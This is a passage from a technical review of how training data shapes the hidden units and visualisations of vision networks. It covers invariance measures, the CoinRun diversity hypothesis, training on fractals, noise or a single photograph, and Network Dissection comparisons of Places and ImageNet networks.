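| FovMax, size 1 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The ordinary network could learn any of these sizes, so its low scores reflect its training images rather than a general inability to recognise large or small digits. After training at size 1, its accuracy was still 98.5% for digits 19% larger, but fell to 85.4% for digits 41% larger and 52.6% for digits 68% larger.

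Training on several sizes helped mainly within the trained range. In *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks* (2021), an extended version of the work, Jansson and Lindeberg trained the ordinary network on sizes from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 4. Neither range improved accuracy on sizes outside it. A network can learn to treat a digit the same as a copy twice as large without learning a general rule about size.

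### Measuring invariance in single hidden units

Accuracy shows whether the whole network tolerates a change, but a visualisation usually concerns one unit. In 2009, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, proposed a score for individual hidden units. They first choose a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds for 1% of random inputs, and count the unit as firing above it. They then take the inputs that activate the unit most, change them slightly, and calculate

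$$S = \frac{L}{G}$$

where L is the share of changed inputs for which the unit fires and G is the share of random inputs for which it fires, normally 0.01. If a unit fires for 30% of the changed inputs, its score is 30. Dividing by G prevents a unit that fires for almost everything from getting a high score.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their networks on outdoor photographs. They tested the units with striped gratings, which they shifted or rotated. They also used patches from natural videos, comparing each patch with the same area up to five frames earlier or later. The table shows the scores for a convolutional deep belief network, the type that Lee and colleagues had used for pictures of faces and cars.

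| Test | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted gratings | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Rotated gratings | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Videos with shifts | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Videos of objects turning in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

Invariance increased with depth in all four tests. But a score of 23 means the units fired for only about 23% of the video patches close to their best inputs. Gratings gave much higher scores, so a simple test pattern can make a unit seem more invariant than it is for natural images.

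In stacked autoencoders without convolution, average invariance rose only modestly with depth. Deeper layers were slightly more invariant to rotation and slightly less invariant to shifts. The training settings had a larger effect. Among single-layer networks, the average score was 25.9 without penalties on the weights or activations and 32.4 with the best combination of both penalties.

Goodfellow and colleagues did not test object size or compare networks trained on aligned and unaligned images. Kanazawa and colleagues later applied the score to size, using MNIST digits shrunk by random amounts. Their network applies each filter to several rescaled copies of its input, and its units were less affected by changes in size than units in an ordinary network. Both networks learned from the same images, so this comparison again shows the effect of architecture. Measuring the score in networks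 that differ only in the alignment of their training images would show how alignment affects single units.

### Position in vision transformers

Vision transformers have no built-in record of where in the image each patch came from, so most add a position embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's location. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, estimated how much of a transformer's response comes from these embeddings and how much from the image itself.

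They first checked the measure on CIFAR-10 photographs shrunk and placed in the corners of a larger frame. Some classes always appeared in the same corner, while others appeared in random ones. As expected, position contributed more to the response for the classes with a fixed corner.

They then compared five ordinary collections. Position contributed least for EuroSAT, which contains satellite images whose landscape features can lie anywhere. It contributed most for SVHN, which contains house numbers and requires the network to read only the middle digit. Three collections of ordinary photographs, including Imagenette, a subset of ten ImageNet classes, lay in between. Removing the embeddings improved accuracy on EuroSAT but greatly reduced it on SVHN. The collections' alignment would predict this order, although they also differ in many other ways. Randomly shifting the training images reduced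 the influence of position, but using more photographs did not. Bruintjes and van Gemert found roughly the same influence in transformers trained on Imagenette and on the full ImageNet.

Some transformers have channels that mostly encode position. *What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) examined DINOv2, a widely used transformer trained without labels. The study used 100 microscope images of materials, because such images have no natural top, bottom or centre. A linear formula could predict a patch's position from the channels, accounting for at least 80% of the variation. A few individual channels tracked position closely, with values that rose smoothly across the image or outwards from its centre, whatever the image showed.

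Pawlowsky and colleagues found a similar bias in a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images and in DINOv3, although DINOv3's encoding uses relative positions. The bias was much weaker in transformers trained with class labels or image captions, so the training task probably matters, although the networks' training images may also have differed.

Top-activating images could be misleading for such a channel. If its highest value is nearly the same for every image, small and irrelevant differences determine which nine rank highest. An observer might still find a feature the nine share and take it for the channel's meaning. Pawlowsky and colleagues did not test this, but plotting a channel's activations by position, as they did, would reveal the problem.

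### What jitter and rescaling assume

Jitter and random rescaling are priors that assume a unit tolerates changes in position and size. The experiments with digits suggest that some units trained on aligned images lack this tolerance, in which case these priors could change the visualisation considerably.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose a first-layer unit in a fully connected network has weights (0, 3, −3, 0), so it responds to an edge between the second and third pixels. Before each step, jitter shifts the image one pixel to the left, one pixel to the right or not at all, with equal probability. Over many steps, the search maximises the average activation:

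$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[3(x_1 - x_2) + 3(x_2 - x_3) + 3(x_3 - x_4)\big] = x_1 - x_4$$

The best image of norm 1 is then (0.71, 0, 0, −0.71), which gives an activation of 0 when it isn't shifted. A search without jitter would return (0, 0.71, −0.71, 0), which shows the edge and gives 4.24. Real shifts are usually smaller relative to the pattern, so jitter would normally distort the image less.

For a convolutional unit, the same shifts matter much less if the search maximises the highest value in the map, because the filter also responds to the edge in its new position. Jitter is therefore riskier for units in fully connected layers and for deep units that depend on exact position. Judging by the accuracies that Jansson and Lindeberg measured, rescaling by up to about 20% would probably be harmless for a network trained on digits of one size, while rescaling by 40% or more might not be. This is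 a guess, because accuracy can stay high even if the activation of a particular unit falls.

Researchers can check a finished picture by moving and resizing it and recording the unit's activation each time, much as Tausani and colleagues did for output units. If activation falls sharply after a small shift, the unit responds partly to the picture's position.

*Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* comes closest to directly testing how training positions affect a visualisation. Szabó and Horváth computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels of an image that most affect the network's answer, for digits at different positions. The maps changed greatly when a digit moved close to the edge in networks trained on central digits, but not in networks trained on digits near the edges. This supports the inference that training positions can affect visualisations, but a saliency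 map shows what affects the answer for one image, not what a hidden unit responds to in general. None of the experiments described here synthesised images for hidden units in networks that differed only in the position or size of their training objects.

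## Experiments that change how varied the training images are

Moving or resizing objects changes only one kind of variety, but researchers have also changed the variety of training images more broadly. In 2020, one team trained networks to play a video game on different numbers of levels, then judged how many of the networks' features made sense to people. Other groups trained networks on artificial images, or on pieces of a single photograph, and examined the filters the networks learned.

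### A network that plays CoinRun

In the game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps to the right, avoiding enemies, saws and lava, to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program arranges each level at random from a small set of drawn objects, so researchers can choose how many levels to train a network on. The layout differs between levels, but the objects look much the same.

The network receives one image of 64×64 pixels at a time. The character is always in the centre, and the shades of two small squares in the top left corner show its speed. The network outputs a probability for each action, and also a value, which is an estimate of the chance of reaching the coin that gives slightly less weight to later success. It has five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. It learned by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to a reward, here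 the coin. After about two billion steps of play, it failed only about one level in 200.

The researchers concentrated on the third convolutional layer, because interpretable features were much harder to find in the others. They grouped its 32 channels with non-negative matrix factorisation. This method starts from a table A with one row for every position in every image and one column for every channel, and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables without negative entries:

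$$A \approx UV, \qquad U \ge 0,\; V \ge 0$$

Each row of V is a feature, a weighted combination of channels, and the matching column of U gives the feature's strength at every position. Most of the features consisted almost entirely of one channel, so they were close to single hidden units.

To find the features that mattered most to the network, the researchers applied the factorisation to attributions instead of activations. An attribution estimates how much an activation contributes to the value. If F(a) is the value that the network computes from the activations a, the attributions are

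$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The integral averages the gradient while all activations rise together from zero to their actual levels. Suppose the value equals a single activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, which wrongly suggests that the activation contributes nothing. On the way from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full amount by which the activation raised the value.

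The researchers also tested whether a feature did what its pictures suggested. They changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored the feature for saws. The share of 10,000 levels that the network failed because of saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures caused by enemies did not increase. Making the saws invisible raised the share to 32.20%, so the network must also have other ways of detecting them. This test supports the label "saw" with evidence from the network's behaviour, which most of the 2009 visualisations lacked.

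### Interpretability and the number of training levels

The researchers tested seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks for each. Two of the researchers then independently judged eight features per network, without being told how many levels it had been trained on. They considered whether a feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its attribution made sense. For example, a background object should not affect the value. Each cell of the table gives the results for both networks, and the last column averages all four judgements.

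| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Interpretable features, first judge | Interpretable features, second judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62%, 64% | 53%, 15% | 9%, 4% | 20% |
| 300 | 67%, 68% | 23%, 14% | 9%, 6% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 75%, 73% | 11%, 15% | 10%, 21% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90%, 90% | 45%, 24% | 26%, 45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 98%, 97% | 90%, 54% | 56%, 73% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99%, 99% | 75%, 90% | 90%, 84% | 85% |
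| 100,000 | 99%, 99% | 91%, 96% | 70%, 78% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so the networks differed in how well they generalised to new levels. With 100 training levels, the network's value estimate rose smoothly during play, which suggests that the network had memorised how much time was left. The features behind this estimate responded to irrelevant background objects.

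As the number of training levels increased from 300 to 1,000, success on unseen levels improved by several percentage points while interpretability stayed about the same. Most of the gain in interpretability came after the networks could already complete 90% of unseen levels.

The researchers call these results illustrative. The judges could sometimes guess that a network had been trained on few levels, because its value changed smoothly. The researchers also stopped collecting judgements once the trend seemed clear, which may have exaggerated it. The judges sometimes disagreed widely. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge found 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%. Still, both judges found far more features interpretable in every network trained on at least 10,000 levels than in almost every network trained on 1,000 or fewer.

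### The diversity hypothesis

Based on these observations, the researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that interpretable features tend to appear at any given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. The levels range from small patterns of pixels, through objects, to the rules of the game.

The argument for "only if" is that people can interpret only fairly general features. When the training data vary little, a network can do well by memorising details, so training does not favour general features.

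The argument for "if" is weaker, and the researchers do not expect this half to always hold, because a feature must also be useful for the task, however varied the data are. They still expect diversity to be enough in most cases because they think a lack of it is usually what prevents networks from generalising.

The differences between the network's layers fit the hypothesis. CoinRun randomises where objects are, and the interpretable features in the third layer detect objects. The game has few distinct visual patterns, and the early layers seemed to contain mostly memorised arrangements of colour. Its rules are few and simple, and features in later layers mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher. But the researchers proposed the hypothesis after seeing this pattern, so the pattern is not an independent test of it. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

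### Clouds of colour and recognisable patches

The two main ways of visualising a unit gave very different results for CoinRun. Activation maximisation produced only featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer, although it gave its usual detailed pictures for the ImageNet network GoogLeNet.

The researchers tried many repairs, none of which noticeably improved the pictures:

- They increased and decreased the jitter. They considered rotation and rescaling less suitable, because the game's images always have the same orientation and scale.
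- They penalised strong activations in the first layer, because the clouds contained many extreme colours such as pure red or black. This made the strongly coloured area smaller but did not otherwise help.
- They maximised combinations of channels instead of single channels. They also searched for an image whose activations pointed in the same direction as those of a real game image, an objective that often makes visualisation easier.
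- They retrained the network with randomly generated drawings for the objects, with noise added to the images and, briefly, with images altered to mislead it.

Top-activating images worked much better. The researchers took a few thousand gameplay images, found the positions where each feature activated most strongly and cut out the surrounding patches. For 16 features of the third layer, the patches showed coins, saws, the ends of platforms, the corners of boxes and walls facing left. Some features had mixed labels, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and one label had a question mark.

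The researchers attribute this to how little visual skill CoinRun requires. A network can recognise a coin from a few pixels in the right arrangement, because nothing else in the game normally looks similar. This shortcut works on game images but behaves unpredictably on others, and gradient ascent soon produces images unlike those in the game. Patches taken from real game images avoid this problem, so they show what the feature detects in practice.

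Two other observations support this explanation. In one image, the ten strongest combinations of position and feature accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution, so the value depended on very few places. The network also made mistakes one would expect from such shortcuts. For a single step, it treated a curved yellow-brown background shape that happened to be next to a wall as if it were a coin, raising the estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%.

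The failed fixes also complicate the hypothesis. The third layer had interpretable features, yet activation maximisation did not produce clear pictures of them. The researchers suggest that a lack of variety in small patterns can spoil the pictures for every later layer, because the gradient has to pass through the early layers. But randomly generated drawings did not help. They conclude that diversity may have to be judged relative to what the task requires. If the network can still solve the game with shortcuts, more varied drawings may not change what it learns.

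### Features that depend on position

A patch shows what activates a feature somewhere in the image, but in CoinRun the same feature can have different meanings in different places. The researchers therefore chose a separate image for every position p:

$$x^*_p = \arg\max_{x \in P} h_p(x)$$

Here P is the probe set and h_p is the feature's activation at position p. They limited how often the same image could win and placed each winning patch at its own position in one large picture. Weak responses appear transparent.

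For a feature that responds to coins, most of the left half of this picture is transparent, because coins never appear there. The top left corner, however, shows white squares, because the feature also responds strongly to the speed display when the character is running right at full speed. An ordinary set of top patches could easily contain only coins and miss the response to the speed display.

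When training images have a fixed layout, one unit can represent two different things. Coins do not appear in the corner, so the later fully connected layers can use a unit's response there as information about speed and its response elsewhere as information about coins.

The coin's position also limits what the label "coin" means. In ordinary levels, the coin is always at the far right end. In later experiments with the coin placed elsewhere, a network trained on ordinary levels ran to the end of the level without going after the coin. So a network with a feature that detects coins may still have learned to treat the end of the level as its goal.

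### Learning from a single photograph

In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) made the most extreme reduction in variety for networks that process photographs. They replaced the ImageNet training photographs with the same number of altered pieces of one large photograph. Each piece covered between a thousandth of the photograph and all of it. They rotated the pieces by up to 35 degrees, mirrored half of them and changed the colours.

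They trained AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, without labels. One of their three training methods, RotNet, rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to identify the angle. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to recognise the ImageNet classes. The table shows the accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
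|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, random weights | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| Pieces of 1 photograph | 19.9 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 27.6 | 21.9 |
| Pieces of 10 photographs | 19.6 | 30.7 | 32.6 | 28.9 | 22.6 |
| Pieces of 1,000 photographs | 21.0 | 33.5 | 36.5 | 34.0 | 29.4 |
| ImageNet without labels | 18.8 | 31.7 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |
| ImageNet with labels | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

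In the first two layers, training on one photograph worked almost as well as training on all of ImageNet without labels. The gap was 8 points in the third layer and nearly 15 in the fifth. The ImageNet networks were trained mostly on whole photographs instead of small pieces, so the number of photographs was not the only difference. But the pattern was the same among the networks trained on 1, 10 and 1,000 photographs, which were all altered in the same way. Using more photographs added 1.1 points in the first layer and 7.5 in the fifth.

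The first-layer filters showed edges at various angles and blobs of colour, much like those of a network trained on ImageNet with labels. This fits the results for natural patches, where Olshausen and Field obtained edges from only ten photographs. In a more demanding test, Asano and colleagues froze the first two layers and retrained the rest of the network on labelled ImageNet photographs. The network reached 52.5% accuracy with the best single-photograph filters, compared with 59.4% for a network trained entirely on ImageNet and 42.6% with random filters.

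Even the first layer needs varied training images, but they can all come from one picture. In a smaller experiment, the first-layer activations of a network trained on 50,000 identical copies of a drawing gave 57.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.8% for random weights. Training on pieces of the drawing of different sizes raised the accuracy to 67.9%. Rotation and colour changes had smaller effects.

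The team also visualised four randomly chosen units per layer in a network trained on one photograph, using both activation maximisation and the nine ImageNet images that activated each unit most. The first layer had typical edge detectors, and the second to fourth layers had units for grids and textures. One unit's top images showed leopard skin. The network had been trained on only one photograph, so "leopard skin" describes the closest match among the ImageNet images rather than something the network had learned about leopards.

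Visualisations of a network trained without labels on a single photograph showed no units for objects such as dog faces, even in the last layers. The single photograph and the missing labels could explain this equally well, because other networks trained without labels on large photograph collections also lacked such units. The sample of four units per layer is also small.

### Fractals

Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, trained ResNet-50 on fractals, shapes that repeat similar patterns at different scales. A program starts from a point x in the plane and repeatedly applies one of two to eight transformations, chosen at random:

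$$x_{t+1} = A_i x_t + b_i$$

Each A rotates, stretches or shears a point, and each b shifts it. The program marks every point it reaches in grey on a black background, which can produce shapes like leaves or snowflakes. Each set of transformations defines a class, and small changes to the numbers in the set give different images of that class. The standard collection has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, and the network learns to predict each image's class.

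The first-layer filters differed visibly from those of networks trained on ImageNet or Places, probably partly because the training images had no colour. In a grey image, each pixel's red, green and blue values are equal, so every training step changes a filter's three colour weights by the same amount. Any differences between these weights come only from their random starting values, as do the weights for the blank margin of MNIST images. Kataoka and colleagues also tried coloured fractals and found that colour had no strong effect on training. *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (2021) nevertheless used coloured fractals so that networks would also learn colour features.

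Filters that look unusual can still be useful. Kataoka and colleagues retrained the fractal network on photographs of 100 ImageNet classes with some of its five groups of layers frozen.

| Frozen groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.7% |
| First | 77.9% |
| First two | 77.5% |
| First three | 71.0% |
| First four | 55.0% |
| All five | 21.2% |

The same architecture reached 75.3% when trained only on photographs. The first two groups of layers therefore helped even when frozen, but freezing the third as well made the network worse than this baseline. The single-photograph networks fell behind at roughly the same depth. The experiment did not include an ImageNet network with the same layers frozen, so it does not show how much of the decline is due to fractals and how much to freezing.

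### Noise and simple shapes

In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) show the clearest link between a property of the training images and a visualisation. They trained networks on several kinds of artificial image, including noise with some of the statistics of photographs and "dead leaves", which are overlapping shapes that cover the whole image. The training was contrastive, meaning that each network learned to give similar activations to two altered pieces of the same image and dissimilar activations to pieces of different images.

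One set of dead leaves images contained only squares with horizontal and vertical sides. When Baradad and colleagues applied activation maximisation to the third and fifth convolutional layers, the network trained on these squares responded only to patterns aligned with the sides of the image. Networks trained on the other artificial collections produced varied, complex patterns, although the researchers judged the pictures only by eye.

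These networks learned from images at least as simple as CoinRun's, yet activation maximisation produced structured pictures instead of clouds. Simple training images alone therefore do not explain the failure on CoinRun. The task may matter more, because contrastive training with random cropping and recolouring makes it harder to rely on a few particular pixels, whereas an agent playing CoinRun can often do so safely.

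However, structured pictures do not always reflect what a network has learned. The researchers also trained new networks on images made by activation maximisation, then tested how well a linear classifier could recognise 100 ImageNet classes from the new networks' activations.

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, random weights | 21% |
| Images synthesised for an untrained ResNet50 | 35% |
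| Images synthesised for a ResNet50 trained on dead leaves | 39% |
| Dead leaves of various shapes | 39% |
| ImageNet | 60% |

Images made from an untrained network were almost as useful as those made from a trained one, so some of the structure in a synthesised image must come from the architecture and the search, including its image priors, rather than from training. A similar control for the pictures of the third and fifth layers would show how much of their structure comes from training.

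Diverse collections tended to give higher accuracy than realistic but narrow ones. Among collections that covered a similar share of the variety in ImageNet, the more realistic ones did slightly better.

In a follow-up, *Procedural Image Programs for Representation Learning*, Baradad, Chen and colleagues (2022) varied diversity more directly. They collected about 21,000 short programs, each of which draws its own kind of abstract image, and changed the number of programs while keeping the total at 100,000 images. Accuracy on the same 100 classes was 42% with 1,089 randomly chosen programs and 48% with all of them, and it was still rising at the largest number. In another experiment, drawing 200 times as many images from the same programs added less than half a percentage point.

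This is a better controlled test of variety than CoinRun, but it measures accuracy, not interpretability. Baradad and colleagues synthesised images for random units at five depths of several networks, but nobody rated how interpretable the images were.

In the same work, a larger network could often tell images from different programs apart by features as simple as background colour, and what it learned was of little use for photographs. Blending six images from different programs removed some of these shortcuts and raised accuracy on the full set of ImageNet classes from 30% to 45%. As the CoinRun researchers suspected, varied images may not help much if the task has an easy solution.

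### Later evidence on the diversity hypothesis

More recent studies provide only indirect evidence about the hypothesis. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, examined networks that play CoinRun and three other games with randomly generated levels. They added a module that sorts game situations into groups according to the network's activations. Fifteen people watched clips from the groups for three of the games and rated statements about how interpretable the groups were. Most average ratings were above 4 out of 5. This suggests that networks trained on varied levels organise situations in ways people can understand. But the module also sharpens the groups during training, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare networks trained on different numbers of levels.

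Scenes in the game Ms. Pac-Man vary much less. In *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger number of rarely active features, to networks that play this game. Some features were interpretable, but fewer than one would expect from work on language models, and many never became active. The shortage fits the hypothesis, while the interpretable ones show that such features can form despite limited variety. But a small game-playing network differs from a language model in so many other ways that neither point is strong evidence.

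The size of the network also matters. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They looked for units whose activations closely match those of a unit in a separately trained model. The number R of such units grew with the total number of units N as

$$R = cN^{\alpha}, \qquad 0.5 \lesssim \alpha \lesssim 0.7$$

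With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so the proportion of units that are shared falls to about 40% of that in the smaller model. The shared units also became more selective in larger models, while the other units remained less selective. The CoinRun researchers asked whether large enough networks might develop interpretable features even without diverse data. Dravid and colleagues compared models of different sizes but did not vary the diversity of the training images, so the question remains open.

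### From a game to photographs

The CoinRun experiment varied the arrangement of a few objects, whereas photographs also differ in texture, lighting, viewpoint and kind of object. The numbers of levels in the table therefore don't correspond to particular numbers of photographs. The networks also learned from rewards instead of labels, and a game's fixed display and viewpoint allow shortcuts that would rarely work on photographs.

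The mechanism could still apply to photographs. If every photograph of a class has the same background, training does little to make a network separate the object from it, and the class's units may respond to both. The single-photograph and fractal experiments suggest that such effects would be strongest in the later layers, because early layers can learn useful filters from very limited material.

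Earlier results that seem to contradict the hypothesis do not necessarily do so, because a clean picture of a unit doesn't show that the unit has learned an interpretable feature. Nguyen and colleagues obtained clearer pictures of buses and cats after selecting training photographs with more uniform poses, and the 2009 networks gave clean pictures for digits. When all the images that activate a unit look alike, one picture can represent them well, even if the unit has merely learned a template or relies on the background. More varied images may force the unit to detect something more general, which a single picture shows less clearly.

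The hypothesis is also hard to test on photographs because it does not define how to measure diversity at a given level of abstraction. One could call MNIST diverse in handwriting or uniform in position, and so explain either clear or unclear features after seeing them. A fair test would fix the measure in advance. Researchers could train one architecture on sets of photographs that are the same size but come from more or fewer sources, as in the single-photograph experiments. People could then judge the hidden units without knowing which set each network was trained on.

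## The same architecture trained on photographs of objects and of scenes

Training one architecture on two collections of photographs is a direct way to see how the images shape its hidden units. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) did this with ImageNet, which mostly shows single objects, and Places, which shows whole scenes. Both networks developed units that respond to objects, but the network trained on scenes had more of them, even though its images were labelled only by place. Later researchers measured this difference automatically but disagreed about how reliably such units detect objects.

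### Early and late layers

Both networks used the AlexNet architecture. One was trained on the contest subset of ImageNet and the other on Places205, which has almost twice as many photographs but only about a fifth as many classes. The training sets therefore differed in size and number of classes as well as in content.

The researchers ran about 200,000 other photographs through both networks. Slightly less than half came from ImageNet's test set and the rest from the scene collection SUN. For each layer, they selected the 100 photographs that produced the highest average activation. The table shows how many of these came from ImageNet.

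| Layer | Network trained on ImageNet | Network trained on Places |
|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional layer, after pooling | 55 | 47 |
| Last hidden layer | 78 | 24 |

A layer with no preference would select about 48 ImageNet photographs. Both networks were close to this number after the second layer, and a clear difference appeared from the fourth convolutional layer onwards. This fits the experiments with fractals and with pieces of a single photograph, in which the training images also mattered most in later layers. But an average over a layer can hide units with the opposite preference.

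The researchers also measured how large a region each unit responds to. They took the images that activated a unit most, covered one small square at a time and recorded how much the activation changed. In the last convolutional layer, the theoretical receptive field is 195 pixels wide, but the region units responded to was only about 72 pixels wide in the Places network and 70 in the ImageNet network. The choice of photographs changed what the units responded to but hardly affected the size of the region.

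### What people saw in the units

To find out what single units respond to, the researchers showed online workers the 60 images that activated each unit most, with the regions that caused the activation picked out. The workers named what the images had in common and marked any that did not fit. They also sorted the theme into one of six types: simple elements and colours, textures and materials, surfaces such as roads, parts of objects, whole objects, and scenes. To check that the workers were paying attention, each set included three unsuitable images that they had to mark.

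A unit's precision is the share of images that fit the theme. If 50 of the 60 images show lamps, for example, the precision is 83%. The researchers analysed only units with a precision above 75%, which were about 60% of the units in each layer.

The ImageNet network had more units for simple elements, colours and parts of objects, while the Places network had more for whole objects and scenes. The researchers attribute this to how much the arrangement of an image's contents can vary. The parts of a dog are always arranged in much the same way, so a network could divide the dog into parts in many ways and still recognise it. Few of these parts would match the ones people have names for. A bed and a lamp can be almost anywhere in a bedroom, so it is useful to detect each separately.

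This explanation resembles the diversity hypothesis from the CoinRun study, because the varied arrangement of objects would favour units that people can interpret. A simpler possible explanation is that each network detects the components of whatever its labels describe, which are parts for objects and objects for scenes. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations because both the labels and the photographs changed.

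### Which objects have their own units

The last convolutional layer has 256 units. In the ImageNet network, 15 of them detected dogs and several more detected parts of dogs, which is unsurprising because ImageNet includes 120 dog breeds. In the Places network, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six each detected a different type of lamp. Another 115 did not detect objects. The researchers suggest that these units may represent textures or parts, or that the network had not finished learning.

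An object might have its own units because it is common in the photographs or because it helps to tell scenes apart. The researchers compared these explanations using 8,220 SUN photographs in which people had outlined and named the objects. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared, and of 0.84 with the number of scene types for which it was the most informative object for recognition.

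An object's usefulness for the task therefore predicts a network's object units better than the object's frequency does. Walls, for instance, appear in most indoor photographs but do little to distinguish a bedroom from an office. But the two correlations come from a single network, and the researchers had to match the workers' labels to SUN's object names by hand.

Another experiment is evidence for the role of useful objects. The researchers removed objects from a photograph one by one, each time choosing the object whose removal least reduced the score for the correct scene, and stopped when the network no longer recognised the scene. For bedrooms, the simplest version the network still recognised contained the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%.

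### Objects that appear together

If two things nearly always appear together in the training photographs, a network may not learn to separate them. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) synthesised images for the class "dumbbell", and the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They suggest that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

The arms probably came from the network's weights, not the image prior. The prior only required statistics typical of natural images, such as similar neighbouring pixels, and used no generator that could have learned to draw arms. But Mordvintsev and colleagues do not report how many training photographs showed arms, or how the network responded to a dumbbell alone. The example also concerns an output unit, so it does not show whether any hidden unit combined dumbbells and arms.

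In the same work, the researchers repeatedly strengthened whatever a layer detected in a photograph of clouds, and animals appeared in the image. They attribute this to the network's training images, most of which showed animals.

### Network Dissection

Asking people to label every unit takes too long for large networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the task with Broden, a collection of labelled images. It combines five existing collections and covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. In most of the images, people had marked which pixels belong to each concept.

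The method first finds each unit's strongest responses. It records the unit's activation at every position in every Broden image and sets a threshold T that only 0.5% of these activations exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

It then enlarges the activation map of each image x to the size of the image and marks the region M where the unit is above its threshold. If L is the region that people labelled as concept c, the match between unit k and the concept is the intersection over union, or IoU:

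$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one. A unit counts as a detector if its IoU for some concept is above 0.04, and it is labelled with the concept that gives the highest IoU. The number of unique detectors in a layer is the number of different labels, so 15 units labelled as dog detectors add only one.

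The cut-off of 0.04 is low. Suppose lamps cover 10,000 pixels in the collection, a unit is above its threshold at 5,000 pixels, and the two regions share 600. The IoU is then 600/14,400 ≈ 0.042, so the unit counts as a lamp detector, even though only 12% of its strongest responses are on lamps and they cover just 6% of all lamp pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

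The activation threshold also favours concepts that cover few pixels. If a concept covers 20% of all pixels and a unit is above its threshold at 0.5% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.5/20 = 0.025, even if all the pixels above the threshold are on the concept. In an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found that looser thresholds assigned more units to colours, textures and large regions. With a loose threshold, one unit sensitive to horses and another sensitive to paintings both matched "brown" best.

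To check the labels, people looked at the image patches that most activated each unit of an AlexNet trained on Places. For units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Automatic labelling is therefore most reliable in the deeper layers, where the two training collections differ most.

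### Places and ImageNet under the new measure

Bau and colleagues applied the method to a late convolutional layer of several architectures, each trained separately on ImageNet and on Places. Training on Places produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet. In the extended version of the paper, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

Layers with more units have more chances to match a concept. When the researchers tripled the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they found many more unique detectors, although the network recognised scenes about as accurately as before. Layer size does not affect the comparison between Places and ImageNet, because an architecture has the same number of hidden units whichever dataset it is trained on.

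Chance differences between training runs are also unlikely to explain the result. AlexNets trained on Places from different random starting weights had similar numbers of unique detectors. Other training settings had a larger effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. A fair comparison of image collections must therefore keep such settings the same.

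### Does Broden favour Places?

Broden is better suited to describing scenes than to distinguishing ImageNet's classes. Its 468 scene labels all come from ADE, a collection made for analysing scenes, which also supplied many of the object labels. A network trained on ImageNet may have separate units for several breeds of dog, but if they all match the label "dog", they count as one unique detector. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that a unit that detects something very specific may have too low an IoU to count at all. They do not test whether these limitations put ImageNet networks at a disadvantage.

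The 2014 study suggests that Broden is not the only reason for the difference. The workers in that study described the units in their own words, and still found more object units in the Places network, even though almost half of the photographs came from ImageNet. But Broden could have made the difference look larger or smaller than it is.

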